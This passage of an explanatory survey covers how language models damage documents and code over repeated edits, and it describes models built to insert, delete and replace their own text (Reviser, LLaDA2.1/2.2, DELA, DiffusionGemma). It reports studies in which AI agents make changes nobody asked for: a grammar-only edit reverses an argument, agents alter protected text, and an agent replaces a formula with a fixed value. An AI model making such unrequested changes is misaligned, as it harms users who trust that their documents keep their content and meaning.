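Distractors had a similar delayed effect. Removing them raised GPT 5.4's score by 0.4 points after two edits but by 6.3 points after 20, from 71.5% to 77.8%. After 20 edits, the gain was 8.4 points for GPT 5.2 and 2.8 points for GPT 4.1. Giving an assistant access to a folder of related files therefore makes each edit slightly harder, and the effect accumulates.

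### Whether the damage compounds

The DELEGATE-52 paper describes errors as "compounding over long interaction". In ordinary use the word can just mean that errors add up, and they clearly do. In the stricter sense of compound interest, each round trip would take the same fraction of whatever is left. GPT 5.4 kept 94.3% after the first round trip, so at a constant rate the score after ten would be

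0.943¹⁰ ≈ 0.56.

It was actually 71.5%. The loss slowed down throughout:

| Round trip | Score afterwards | Points lost in this round trip | Share of the previous score kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 94.3% | 5.7 | 94.3% |
| 4th | 82.0% | 3.4 | 96.0% |
| 7th | 74.6% | 1.8 | 97.6% |
| 10th | 71.5% | 0.6 | 99.2% |

A longer experiment, with 100 edits, shows the same pattern. GPT 5.4 lost 27.1 points over the first 20 edits and 14.2 over the next 80, ending at 58.7%. Its score never levelled off, but it fell about an eighth as fast over the last 80 edits as over the first 20.

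Part of the reason is that the test reuses instructions. With about seven pairs of instructions and ten round trips, most runs use some pairs twice, and the 100-edit runs use each one many times. In another experiment, the researchers compared the usual rotation with runs that repeated a single pair ten times. GPT 5.4's scores were almost the same after one round trip, but after ten it scored 66.9% with the rotation and 87.1% with the repeated pair. Repeating an edit that a document has already come through intact seems unlikely to damage it, while a new kind of edit can damage it in new ways. The researchers therefore expect larger losses in a test with ten different pairs.

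Repetition can't fully explain why the losses shrink. Every set of files has at least four pairs of instructions, so no pair repeats in the first four round trips. Yet GPT 5.4's losses were already shrinking over those trips, from 5.7 points to 5.0, 3.9 and 3.4.

Differences between documents probably explain some of the rest. Suppose that half of all documents lose 10% of what remains in every round trip and the other half lose nothing. The average is 95% after one round trip and 67% after ten, whereas a constant 5% loss would leave 60% after ten. The average falls more and more slowly because the fragile documents have less left to lose. The large failures fit this account. In the first round trip, 13.9% of GPT 5.4's runs had one. Among the runs that had none before the last round trip, only 3.9% had one in that trip.

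The scoring also contributes. Once $1,540 has become $1,450, changing it to $1,405 costs nothing more, because the entry was already wrong.

Earlier damage could still cause further damage. A judge found that earlier errors had made the instruction impossible to carry out in 8% of the worst-scoring edits, for example because the items it referred to were gone. But on average, damaged documents show no sign of losing content faster than fresh ones. Each edit starts in a new session, which may help because it removes the record of the model's own mistakes that drives self-conditioning, although the mistakes remain in the file.

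The same test applies to the claim that the effect of document size "snowballs". Each additional 1,000 tokens lowered GPT 5.4's score by about 0.7 points after one round trip and 3.6 after ten, a fivefold increase. If every round trip had added the same penalty, the increase would have been tenfold. Larger documents do end up much worse, but a constant penalty per round trip would be more than enough to explain this.

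### The dispute over tools

In the main experiment, the model received every file in its prompt and wrote out the edited documents in a single response. Results were worse when the researchers gave four models a basic harness with tools to read, write and delete files, run Python code and signal that they had finished.

| Model | Score after 20 edits, without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 71.5% | 68.3% |
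| GPT 5.2 | 66.1% | 63.4% |
| GPT 5.1 | 60.5% | 52.1% |
| GPT 4.1 | 49.5% | 40.4% |

This happened even though the harness should have made distractors less of a problem, since it listed them only by name and the models opened about a fifth of them or fewer. The harness also used two to nearly five times as many input tokens.

Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, objected to this comparison in *LLMs corrupt your documents when you delegate*, a Hacker News discussion of the paper. A model that reads a whole file and then writes a whole file is still regenerating the document, with an extra step. The basic harness had none of the find-and-replace or insert commands that current coding agents use. Willison concluded that the results reflect the design of the harness more than the models.

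Willison also acknowledged that the models could have run string replacements in Python, and the prompt let them choose between writing code and writing files directly. GPT 5.4 used only code in a little under half of its tasks and only direct file writing in about as many, so the objection applies to a large share of the edits, but not all.

Find and replace would not help much with the ledger, because splitting a file into categories means moving every entry. The safest method for this task is a short program that copies each row without the model retyping it, which the Python tool allowed. The model would still have to classify the entries correctly. A better harness could also count the entries and add up the amounts before and after each edit, which would catch the missing taxi fare and the swapped digits.

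In its notes of May 2026, Microsoft similarly conceded that DELEGATE-52 is a stress test and that its harness should not be taken as representative of production systems, which can reduce such errors with verification loops and specialised tools. That is plausible, but the notes include no measurements of how much these help. Microsoft also acknowledged that the score covers neither task completion nor user satisfaction. A model could therefore score 71.5% even if it made every edit the user asked for, because it damaged other entries along the way.

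An experiment would settle the dispute if it repeated the same edits on the same documents, using the strongest current models and a harness with proper editing tools and checks. Nobody seems to have published one yet.

### Newer agents still change protected content

The nearest substitute, *The Last Mile Is the File* (Wu and Wu, 2026), tests single requests. Wu and Wu gave three products, including OpenAI's Codex with GPT-6 Sol, 170 tasks with Word, Excel and PowerPoint files. Each task specifies what must change and what must stay the same, and an agent passes only if it gets both completely right.

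| Tasks | Codex | WorkBuddy | Doubao |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, one file | 42 of 50 | 43 of 50 | 29 of 50 |
| Medium | 44 of 70 | 37 of 70 | 35 of 70 |
| Hard, three linked files | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 |

On the easy tasks, Codex made every requested change correctly, and all eight of its failures occurred because a hidden worksheet had become visible. This is harmless in most workbooks, though a worksheet is sometimes hidden for a good reason. On the hard tasks, Codex returned 49 usable sets of files, and all 49 failed the check that the rest of the Word text was unchanged.

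The zero scores look worse than they are, because a single failed check fails a task and the checks may reject some acceptable alternatives. Wu and Wu also had no human reviewers judge the files. Every request started from a clean file, so the study can't show whether damage accumulates, but it does show that later models than those in DELEGATE-52 still make unrequested changes.

An edit that leaves a document correct can still cause errors later. In one test, according to the person who ran it, WorkBuddy replaced a spreadsheet formula for an average with the number the formula produced at the time. The spreadsheet was correct when WorkBuddy returned it, but the average will be out of date as soon as somebody changes one of the underlying figures, and the error will seem to come from that later edit.

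### Code that becomes harder to extend

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) measures this kind of hidden damage in code by having coding agents repeatedly extend their own programs. The test, first released in March 2026, now has 36 problems, split into a total of 196 stages called checkpoints. In one problem, the agent first builds a tool that searches Python files. It then adds support for two more programming languages, searches by code structure, automatic fixes, and three further languages, in that order. At each checkpoint the agent sees the new requirements and its existing code, but not the earlier conversation or the tests.

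An agent that wrote its first version for Python alone may have to rewrite much of it at the second checkpoint. The more tempting option is to squeeze another special case into a function that already works. To measure the result, Orlanski and colleagues first give each function a weight:

weight = complexity × √(lines of code).

A function's complexity is the number of independent paths through it, which goes up with every "if". Its weight is its complexity times the square root of its number of lines. Erosion is the share of the program's total weight that belongs to functions with a complexity above 10. Suppose a program has one function with a complexity of 20 and 100 lines, and four with a complexity of 5 and 25 lines each. The large function weighs 20 × 10 = 200 and the small ones weigh 5 × 5 = 25 each, so erosion is 200 ÷ 300, or 67%. A second measure, verbosity, is the share of lines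 that are duplicated or match known patterns of wasteful code.

Erosion increased in 77% of the runs and verbosity in 75.5%. The average number of highly complex functions rose from 3.6 to 23.7 over the course of a problem. In one program written by Claude Opus 4.7, the main function grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight checkpoints, partly because it repeated nearly identical code for each of seven options.

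The share of checkpoints at which an agent passed the tests of the core features also fell, from 64.6% at the start of a problem to 35.5% at the end. No agent solved a whole problem, and the best of the 15 models, GPT 5.5, passed every test at 14.8% of checkpoints. This last measure is strict because tests from earlier checkpoints carry over, so one early mistake can fail all the later checkpoints. Later checkpoints may also be harder, so bad code may not explain the whole decline in working features.

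For comparison, the study measured 473 Python projects with public histories. The agents' code was 2.0 times as eroded and 2.3 times as verbose as the human average, and erosion grew about five times as fast per step. The speed comparison is weak because a checkpoint always adds features, while the step between two versions of a human project might be a small fix or years of work. It is more telling that erosion rose in only 53% of the human projects.

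Prompting GPT 5.5 with a list of bad coding habits to avoid reduced its erosion from 0.49 to 0.21, but also reduced the share of checkpoints at which it passed all tests from 14.8% to 9.2%. For most models, code written with such prompts started cleaner but got worse at about the same rate as without them.

Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench*, a leaderboard for the test, listed scores for newer models in November 2026. GPT-6 Astra had the best result, fully passing 32 of the 196 checkpoints (16.3%), compared with 29 for GPT 5.5. Its verbosity of 0.16 was half that of GPT 5.5 and slightly below the human average of 0.19, but its erosion was higher, at 0.56. Claude Opus 5.5's erosion was 0.70 at medium effort and 0.50 at a higher setting, so some of the damage seems to depend on the effort setting. These scores are averages over all checkpoints, so they don't show whether the newer models' code still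 gets worse from one checkpoint to the next.

A document can probably get worse over many edits as exceptions and qualifications accumulate in whichever section already covers the subject. Models reportedly tend to append corrections instead of replacing the obsolete text. *Nothing to See Here* (2026) examines a related problem, in which traces of earlier versions stay in a model's work after a user has withdrawn something.

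### Changes of meaning under light editing

DELEGATE-52 can't test requests to polish a text, because no second request would reverse the edit. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, studied such requests using 86 student essays on self-driving cars, written in 2021. The students had revised their own essays after comments from an expert. The researchers gave the same drafts and comments to three small models, GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku. Their instructions ranged from a general revision to minimal edits or grammar corrections only.

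Abdulhai and colleagues compared the revisions by turning each essay into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The students' revisions moved their essays a short way in many different directions, while the models' revisions moved them further and mostly in the same direction. This happened even when the instructions were to make minimal edits or correct only the grammar, though the shifts were largest when the models had to complete or expand an essay.

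Such measurements mix meaning with style, so a single example may be more convincing. One student concluded that America might not be ready for self-driving cars, because the benefits did not outweigh the drawbacks. Claude Haiku, instructed to fix only the grammar, wrote that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits but kept the conclusion, so the argument no longer made sense. Few readers would notice this change in what was supposed to be a grammar correction.

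The models' minimal edits also raised the number of adjectives by 40% to 87% and cut pronouns by 31% to 56%, while the students typically changed the count of any part of speech by less than 5%. With fewer pronouns, the edited text contained less of the writer's own experience, which the models often replaced with more formal and general claims.

The expert's comments often asked for changes to the content, so a model that was given them and told to correct only the grammar had conflicting guidance, and some of its changes may have been attempts to follow the expert. That conflict is unlikely to be the main cause of the changes, since the models changed the emotional tone of the essays even more when they worked without the comments. The models are small and all the essays are on one topic, so the size of the effect may be quite different for a stronger model editing a technical report.

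Each model edited each essay only once. If every pass pushes a text in the same direction, many light edits could move it far from what the author meant without any single version looking like a major rewrite. Alternatively, the first pass may do most of the harm, leaving the text so close to the model's usual style that later passes change little. The DELEGATE-52 runs that repeated a single pair of edits suggest the second possibility, but those edits had exact instructions, and "correct the grammar" leaves much more up to the model.

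## Models that can insert, delete and replace text they have already written

In the systems described so far, the model sends a patch or a new version, and software outside the model changes the file. Researchers have also built models that can themselves insert, delete or replace text as they write.

### Early models that edit

The Levenshtein Transformer (2019) is named after the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one text into another. In each round, the model deletes tokens, inserts placeholders and fills the placeholders with new tokens. It needs only about three rounds on a translation task, but each round processes the whole sentence. Diab measured its total computation at about 4.2 times that of an ordinary model of the same size.

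DiffusER (2022) treated writing as repeatedly editing a rough or random starting text. SequenceMatch (2024) made a smaller change, adding a backspace action to an autoregressive model, which learned to use it by imitation.

### Reviser

Diab's Reviser (September 2026), the small autoregressive model described earlier, outputs insert, move, delete and stop actions, which a program carries out. Each move shifts the cursor by a power of two, from 1 to 512 tokens, and each deletion removes the token to the left of the cursor. The network's only input is the list of past actions, so one action takes as long as one token in an ordinary model. Reviser uses about 1.2 to 1.5 actions for each token it keeps.

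When Reviser edits an existing draft, the cursor starts at the end and works backwards. Here is how it could correct a sentence from the survey report, if each word is one token and ^ marks the cursor:

| Action | Text afterwards |
|---|---|
| (start) | The survey went to 1,200 people and half replied ^ |
| Move left 1 | The survey went to 1,200 people and half ^ replied |
| Delete | The survey went to 1,200 people and ^ replied |
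| Insert "60%" | The survey went to 1,200 people and 60% ^ replied |
| Move left 2 | The survey went to 1,200 people ^ and 60% replied |
| Move left 1 | The survey went to 1,200 ^ people and 60% replied |
| Delete | The survey went to ^ people and 60% replied |
| Insert "1,000" | The survey went to 1,000 ^ people and 60% replied |
| Stop | (the program returns the text) |

That takes eight actions, only one fewer than the nine words in the sentence. But if 300 words came before the sentence, Reviser would still need only eight actions, while a model that rewrites the whole text would have to write 309 words.

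Diab compared an editing version, Reviser-Edit, with an ordinary model of the same size that rewrites the whole text. Both were trained on the same examples in the same order, but they started from different models. The main test was CoEdIT, a collection of short edits that correct grammar, paraphrase a sentence or make it more neutral. Its measure, SARI, is based on how correctly words are added, kept and deleted, judged against the original and a reference edit. Reviser-Edit scored 7.2 points higher with 100 million parameters and 4.5 points higher with 300 million. It took a third as many steps and about a third of the time.

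Copying the input unchanged scores 57.9 on this test, however, slightly better than the smaller Reviser-Edit (57.6). Most of Reviser-Edit's advantage over the rewriter comes from requests to make a text neutral, where the rewriter changed words it should have kept. On those requests, Reviser-Edit scored 66.5 and 68.7 at the two sizes, the rewriter scored 49.0 and 57.2, and copying scored 69.1. So the gain mostly shows that cursor edits do less damage, not that they correct text better. Reviser-Edit also saved some of its time by leaving most texts it was meant to paraphrase nearly unchanged.

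The rewriter was better at two things that matter for revision:

| Measure | Rewriter, 100M | Reviser-Edit, 100M | Rewriter, 300M | Reviser-Edit, 300M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output identical to the reference edit | 5.5% | 12.5% | 7.5% | 14.1% |
| Grammar correction (F0.5, out of 1) | 0.357 | 0.266 | 0.398 | 0.323 |
| Already edited text left alone | 41% | 31% | 48% | 33% |

For the last row, Diab gave each model the reference edit as its input, so the right response was to change nothing. Reviser-Edit makes smaller changes than the rewriter, but it is more likely to make one when none is needed. Over many rounds of editing, these unnecessary changes could do a lot of harm.

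Diab also had Reviser continue the opening of a text and used three AI judges to compare its output with that of an ordinary left-to-right model of the same size. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 clearly preferred the ordinary model's text, and Reviser won 16% to 31% of their verdicts. The third judge, a smaller model called Skywork, slightly preferred Reviser at 100 million parameters but not at 300 million. Versions of Reviser that jumped around the text more tended to write worse. Versions trained on an order that imitates human keystrokes rarely moved the cursor and wrote about as well as a version that worked strictly from left to right.

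To teach the model to delete, Diab added a wrong token and its immediate deletion before about 5% of the tokens in the training examples. When the trained models had just repeated a word, they deleted it 85% to 87% of the time. But when Diab planted a plausible wrong word, they deleted it only 5% of the time, compared with 4% for a correct word. In free writing, nearly every deletion removed the token typed just before it. This is closer to fixing a typing slip than to revision, although results from models this small are weak evidence of what a large model would learn.

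### How masked diffusion models fill in blanks

Masked diffusion models take a different route. During training, a program hides a random share of the tokens in a text and the model has to predict them. Yao (2026), in *Targeted Remasking*, gives the training loss, which the model learns to make as small as possible:

L = −E[ (1/|M|) × Σ log p(xᵢ | z) ], summed over the positions i in M.

Here x is the original text, z is the same text with some tokens masked, M is the set of masked positions and |M| is their number. E means the average over many texts and choices of which tokens to mask. If two tokens are masked and the model gives the right ones probabilities of 0.5 and 0.25, the loss is (0.69 + 1.39) ÷ 2 = 1.04. The loss is zero if the model gives every right token a probability of 1.

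To write, many of these models work through the text in blocks. In LLaDA2.1, a family of models from Ant Group, a block is usually 32 tokens, and the basic procedure is:

1. Add a block of 32 masks after the text so far.
2. Predict a token for every mask in the block at once.
3. Fill in the masks whose best prediction has a probability above a threshold, such as 0.7. If too few qualify, fill in the most confident ones anyway.
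4. Repeat with the new tokens as context until no masks are left.
5. Freeze the block and start the next one.

Step 3 applies only to masks, so the basic form can't change a token it has filled in. Training reinforces this restriction because the loss counts only the hidden positions, so the model never learns to judge whether a visible word is right.

Filling several blanks at once also causes mistakes that an autoregressive model would not make. In "about ___ ___ of them replied", both "sixty percent" and "three fifths" might fit. The model predicts the word for each blank without taking into account the word it chooses for the other, so it could write "three percent". A high threshold makes this less likely but slows the model down. This is a large part of why researchers want these models to correct themselves.

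### Replacing a token or masking it again

ReMDM, the method in *Remasking Discrete Diffusion Models with Inference-Time Scaling* (2025), turns some filled tokens back into masks at each step, and the model fills them in again. It picks the tokens at random, so it remasks good tokens as well as bad ones.

*LLaDA2.1* (Bie, Cao and colleagues, 2026) lets the model replace a token directly. After each filling step, the model rechecks the tokens already in the block. It overwrites a token if a different one is now the most probable for that position and has a probability above a threshold (0.5 in the standard setting). To prepare the model for this, the researchers replaced some words in the training texts with random ones and trained it to restore the originals.

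Yao points out that this rule can't remove a bad word unless the model gives a single replacement a high enough probability. After "He felt very", LLaDA2.1 gave "purple" a probability of 0.00002, which means the word was almost certainly wrong by the model's own estimate. But "purple" stayed because "sad" had a probability of 0.12 and "happy" 0.11, both below the required 0.5. The rule can also replace correct text. In a question whose answer was 857, the model changed a correct 8 to a 6 because the 6 had a probability of 0.64 at that moment.

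Yao's alternative, in two papers from April and May 2026, turns any low-probability token back into a mask. In the second example, the model masked the 8, filled in more of the surrounding text, and then chose 8 again with a probability of 0.94. The method needs no extra training. A cap on how often the model may mask the same position stops it from looping.

*Remask, Don't Replace* compares the methods on GSM8K, a test of 1,319 school maths problems, using the 16-billion-parameter LLaDA2.1. The last column shows how many times the network runs per token of output, which is once for an ordinary autoregressive model.

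| How the model finds suspect tokens | What it does with them | Accuracy | Runs per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | Nothing | 86.58% | 0.28 |
| At random, small budget | Masks them | 87.11% | 0.43 |
| At random, large budget | Masks them | 91.28% | 2.88 |
| It prefers another token (LLaDA2.1's rule) | Replaces them | 89.54% | 0.26 |
| It prefers another token | Masks them | 89.76% | 0.27 |
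| The token has a low probability | Replaces them | 89.39% | 0.26 |
| The token has a low probability | Masks them | 91.13% | 0.58 |

When LLaDA2.1 uses its own method of finding errors, masking tokens instead of replacing them makes a difference of only about three problems out of 1,319. Masking helps when the model also looks for low-probability tokens. Random masking can match that result but takes about five times as many runs, so picking tokens carefully mainly saves computation.

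Yao chose the settings on GSM8K and kept them for 16 other tests. The method improved 15 of the 17 scores, but the average gain across all 17 was only 0.9 points, and it needed two to three times as many runs as direct replacement. On seven of the tests it needed more than one run per token, which removes its main advantage over an autoregressive model. It also had almost no effect on two older diffusion models that had not been trained to make corrections.

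### Training a model to correct its own mistakes

A model that learns to repair random words is trained on sentences like "Paris is the banana of France", but its own mistakes look more like "Lyon is the capital of France". This is the same kind of mismatch as exposure bias.

Yao (2026), in *Self-Generated Error Training for Token Editing in Diffusion Language Models*, therefore had LLaDA2.1 fill in the masks in a training text, then trained it to change its wrong guesses and keep the right ones. After a short round of this training in June 2026, accuracy rose by 0.88 points on TriviaQA (general knowledge), 1.63 on PIQA (everyday physics) and 5.47 on CMATH (Chinese primary-school maths). On AIME 2025, a hard maths competition, the model solved 9 of 30 problems both before and after. It made fewer edits on all four tests, which suggests that it had stopped changing some words unnecessarily.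 But its answers on CMATH became much longer, and the number of times the model ran per problem rose from 101 to 255.

The CMATH gain is hard to trust. The original model scored 82.33% in this study and 92.26% in *Remask, Don't Replace*, although Yao wrote both papers and used the official decoding settings in each. The specially trained model scored 87.80%, which is lower than the original model's score in the other study. *Targeted Remasking* also reports a gain of 5.92 points on CMATH from masking suspect tokens, while *Remask, Don't Replace* reports 0.09. Differences in the prompts, length limits or scoring probably explain most of these discrepancies. If so, the larger gains come partly from fixing errors that a better set-up would avoid.

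The lookahead method of Zhou and colleagues (October 2026), which rewrites a draft several times before committing to any tokens, also trains a model on drafts that another model wrote, with their mistakes left in. Up to two extra rewrites raised accuracy but made the model slower:

| Extra rewrites before each commitment | AIME 2025 | HumanEval+ (code) | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.3% | 81.7% | 43–44 |
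| One | 36.7% | 82.3% | 25–31 |
| Two | 40.0% | 84.1% | 14–16 |

With two extra rewrites, the model solved two more of the 30 AIME problems but ran at about a third of the speed. A similar model with standard training scored 23.3% on AIME and 74.4% on HumanEval+, so more than half of the improvement over that model on both tests came without any extra rewriting. Three or four extra rewrites made the AIME results worse.

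### Deciding whether to edit at all

*DELA* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) leaves the diffusion model unchanged and adds a small controller with about 200 million parameters. The diffusion model writes a complete answer. The controller then reads all of it and can insert blanks, delete a span, mask doubtful tokens or stop. The diffusion model fills in the blanks and masked tokens. Unlike LLaDA2.1, which can't change a block once it is finished, the controller can return to any part of the draft.

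On HumanEval, a test of 164 short programming tasks, the results with an 8-billion-parameter model were:

| Method | Tasks solved | Runs of the model |
|---|---|---|
| First draft only | 37.2% | 256 |
| ReMDM | 38.4% | 512 |
| DELA, masking only | 40.9% | 261 |
| DELA, all actions | 42.7% | 264 |

DELA also gained 5.2 points on GSM8K, 2.6 on MATH (competition problems) and 4.0 on MBPP, another coding test. Across all 164 HumanEval tasks, it masked tokens only 24 times, inserted text twice and deleted text once. It changed only 15 answers, and its final answers solved nine more tasks than its first drafts.

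Feng and colleagues trained the controller in three stages. In the first, they damaged texts on purpose and trained it to undo the damage. It learned how to make edits but not when to leave a text alone. On HumanEval, it edited every answer, broke 43 of the 61 correct ones and fixed none. The second stage rewarded edits that improved the text, which brought the score back to that of the first drafts. Only the third stage, which used feedback from the same kinds of task as the tests, produced a gain. It's much less clear where such feedback would come from for reports, because a report can't be checked by running it, as code can.

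### Changing the length of a text

Replacing tokens works badly when a word is missing. Suppose a model writes "The survey went 1,000 people in May", without the "to". If it can only replace tokens, it has to change "1,000" to "to", "people" to "1,000", "in" to "people" and "May" to "in", and then find room for "May". If it can also insert tokens, it only has to add one blank for "to".

In November 2026, Wang, Gong and colleagues added insertion and deletion to the 16-billion-parameter LLaDA2.1 (*Beyond Replacement*). At each position, the model can also predict a delete symbol, which removes the token there, or an insert symbol, which puts a blank in front of it. The program then cuts the block or adds blanks at the end to keep it at 32 tokens. To create training examples, a program lines up the model's draft with the correct text by finding the longest sequence of tokens that appears in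 both in the same order. It marks the remaining tokens for replacement, deletion or insertion.

The training took 3,700 hours on H200 chips. A model that had the same training data but could only replace tokens averaged 54.86 on twelve tests. The model that could also insert and delete them averaged 57.10 and wrote about 15% more tokens per run. Most of the gain came from two tests, one of puzzles with unfamiliar rules and one of code, where scores rose by more than 10 points each. Scores on the other ten rose by about half a point on average, and the score on AIME 2025 fell from 30% to 24%.

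The difference was much larger when the model filled in all 32 blanks at once and had to repair the result. The average was then 27.52 with replacement only and 47.19 with insertion and deletion. Even the higher score is well below what the model achieves when it fills in the blanks more carefully.

Ant Group uses the same kind of editing in LLaDA2.2, a diffusion model released in July 2026. The model has 100 billion parameters and a context window of 128,000 tokens, according to *LLaDA2.2-flash*, the model card from the group's AI lab, inclusionAI. The card compares it with Ling-2.6-flash, a left-to-right model from the same lab. On SWE-bench Pro, which tests repairs to real software, LLaDA2.2 scored 30.10 and Ling scored 31.88 with the same harness. On a version of the test with several programming languages, they scored 25.00 and 33.73. LLaDA2.2 did better on two of the tool-use tests,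 MCP-Atlas and τ²-Bench, and generated 1.7 to 2.3 times as many tokens per second.

### How far back a model can edit

The tests of LLaDA2.2 used blocks of 32 tokens, or about 24 words. Its context window holds 128,000 tokens, but a model that writes in blocks can only read the earlier ones, not change them. If LLaDA2.2 wrote the survey report this way, it could no longer change section 2 by the time it reached section 9, and neither could an autoregressive model.

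Generating text in blocks saves a lot of computation because the model stores its calculations for finished text and reuses them. A change near the beginning would make the stored results for everything after it out of date. DELA avoids this by waiting to edit until the draft is complete. In one test, this approach took 0.46 seconds per answer, compared with 0.82 seconds when the controller could edit the whole text after every block.

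Larger blocks would let a model reach further back. Wang, Gong and colleagues tried this without retraining their model, which had learned with blocks of 32:

| Tokens in a block | Replacement only | With insertion and deletion |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 54.86 | 57.10 |
| 64 | 53.86 | 56.28 |
| 128 | 36.97 | 51.34 |
| 256 | 6.45 | 13.19 |

The collapse at 256 probably comes more from the training than from the block size, since a Google model works with blocks of that size. O'Donoghue and Flennerhag (2026) announced it in June as an experimental open model in *DiffusionGemma*. The model starts each block with 256 random tokens instead of masks. According to Google's *Diffusion in Text Generation Explained*, if the probability of a token drops as the text around it changes, the model swaps it for a new random token and tries again. It can therefore change any position in the block until the block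 is finished.

Random tokens are harder for a model to handle than masks, because a mask shows where something is missing, while the model has to recognise that a random word is wrong. Zhou and colleagues prove, under some simplifying assumptions, that this makes such models harder to train. But editing also requires recognising wrong words, so the harder training may be more useful for revision. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) finds behaviours in the model that include going back to correct earlier choices and settling the length of an answer early on.

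Even so, a 256-token block is only about 190 words. NVIDIA's *DiffusionGemma 26B A4B IT* lists a context window of 256,000 tokens for the model, so the part it can still change is about a thousandth of what it can read. A 10,000-token report would take 40 blocks, and by the end the model could revise only the last one.

### Commercial models

Companies mostly promote diffusion models for their speed. *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026) gives an average speed of about 1,500 tokens per second on one H100 chip, with each run of the network producing about 20 tokens. Google built DiffusionGemma by converting Gemma 4, an autoregressive model. The report says the conversion made the model's answers somewhat worse and recommends it for uses where speed matters most. Developers have adapted DiffusionGemma for speech recognition and for drafting radiology reports.

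The technical report names two other diffusion models, Google's own Gemini Diffusion and Inception Labs' Mercury, that are available only through their companies' online services. Google used OpenRouter, a separate public service, to include a newer version, Mercury 2, in its speed comparison. Outsiders can't examine how such models correct themselves, so most of the detailed evidence comes from open models like LLaDA.

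In *The Bitter Lesson of Diffusion Language Models for Agentic Workflows*, Lu, Ding and colleagues tested LLaDA, Dream and other diffusion models on tasks that required long planning or precisely formatted commands. They concluded that the models' efficiency did not make them effective agents. This may not hold for the newest models, since LLaDA2.2 was trained specifically for such work.

### Long documents

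The tests of these models are a poor guide to how they would revise a report. Diab's continuations had at most 220 actions, and the answers DELA edited were typically about 200 tokens long. Some of the maths solutions in Yao's tests averaged more than 5,000 tokens, the length of a short report, but the tests scored only the final answer, so a solution could contradict itself and still get full marks.

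Longer blocks would not solve the whole problem, because these models mostly look for tokens that don't fit their context. Suppose a model could edit the entire survey report, and someone had just changed 1,200 to 1,000 in section 2. "Half" in section 9 would now be wrong, but it may still have a high probability because it fits with "50%" in section 5. Even if the model masked "half", it would fill in the blank based on the rest of the report, including the outdated "50%", and might well write "half" again. It would have to mask both passages together, so it would need to detect that they depend on the same figure. Reviser's failure to delete plausible wrong words suggests that this is a significant problem.

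Moving a section is even harder, because none of these models has an action that moves text (Reviser's "move" only moves the cursor). To put section 6 before section 3, Reviser would have to delete section 6 one token at a time and then write it again, which is about as slow as moving it by find and replace. *Diff Diffusion* and similar work on code may help, but their edits are still changes to tokens.

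For now, a diffusion model that has to revise a long file can use the same tools as any other model. In the SWE-bench tests, LLaDA2.2 could insert and delete tokens within the block it was writing, but it worked through Claude Code, which made the changes to the files.
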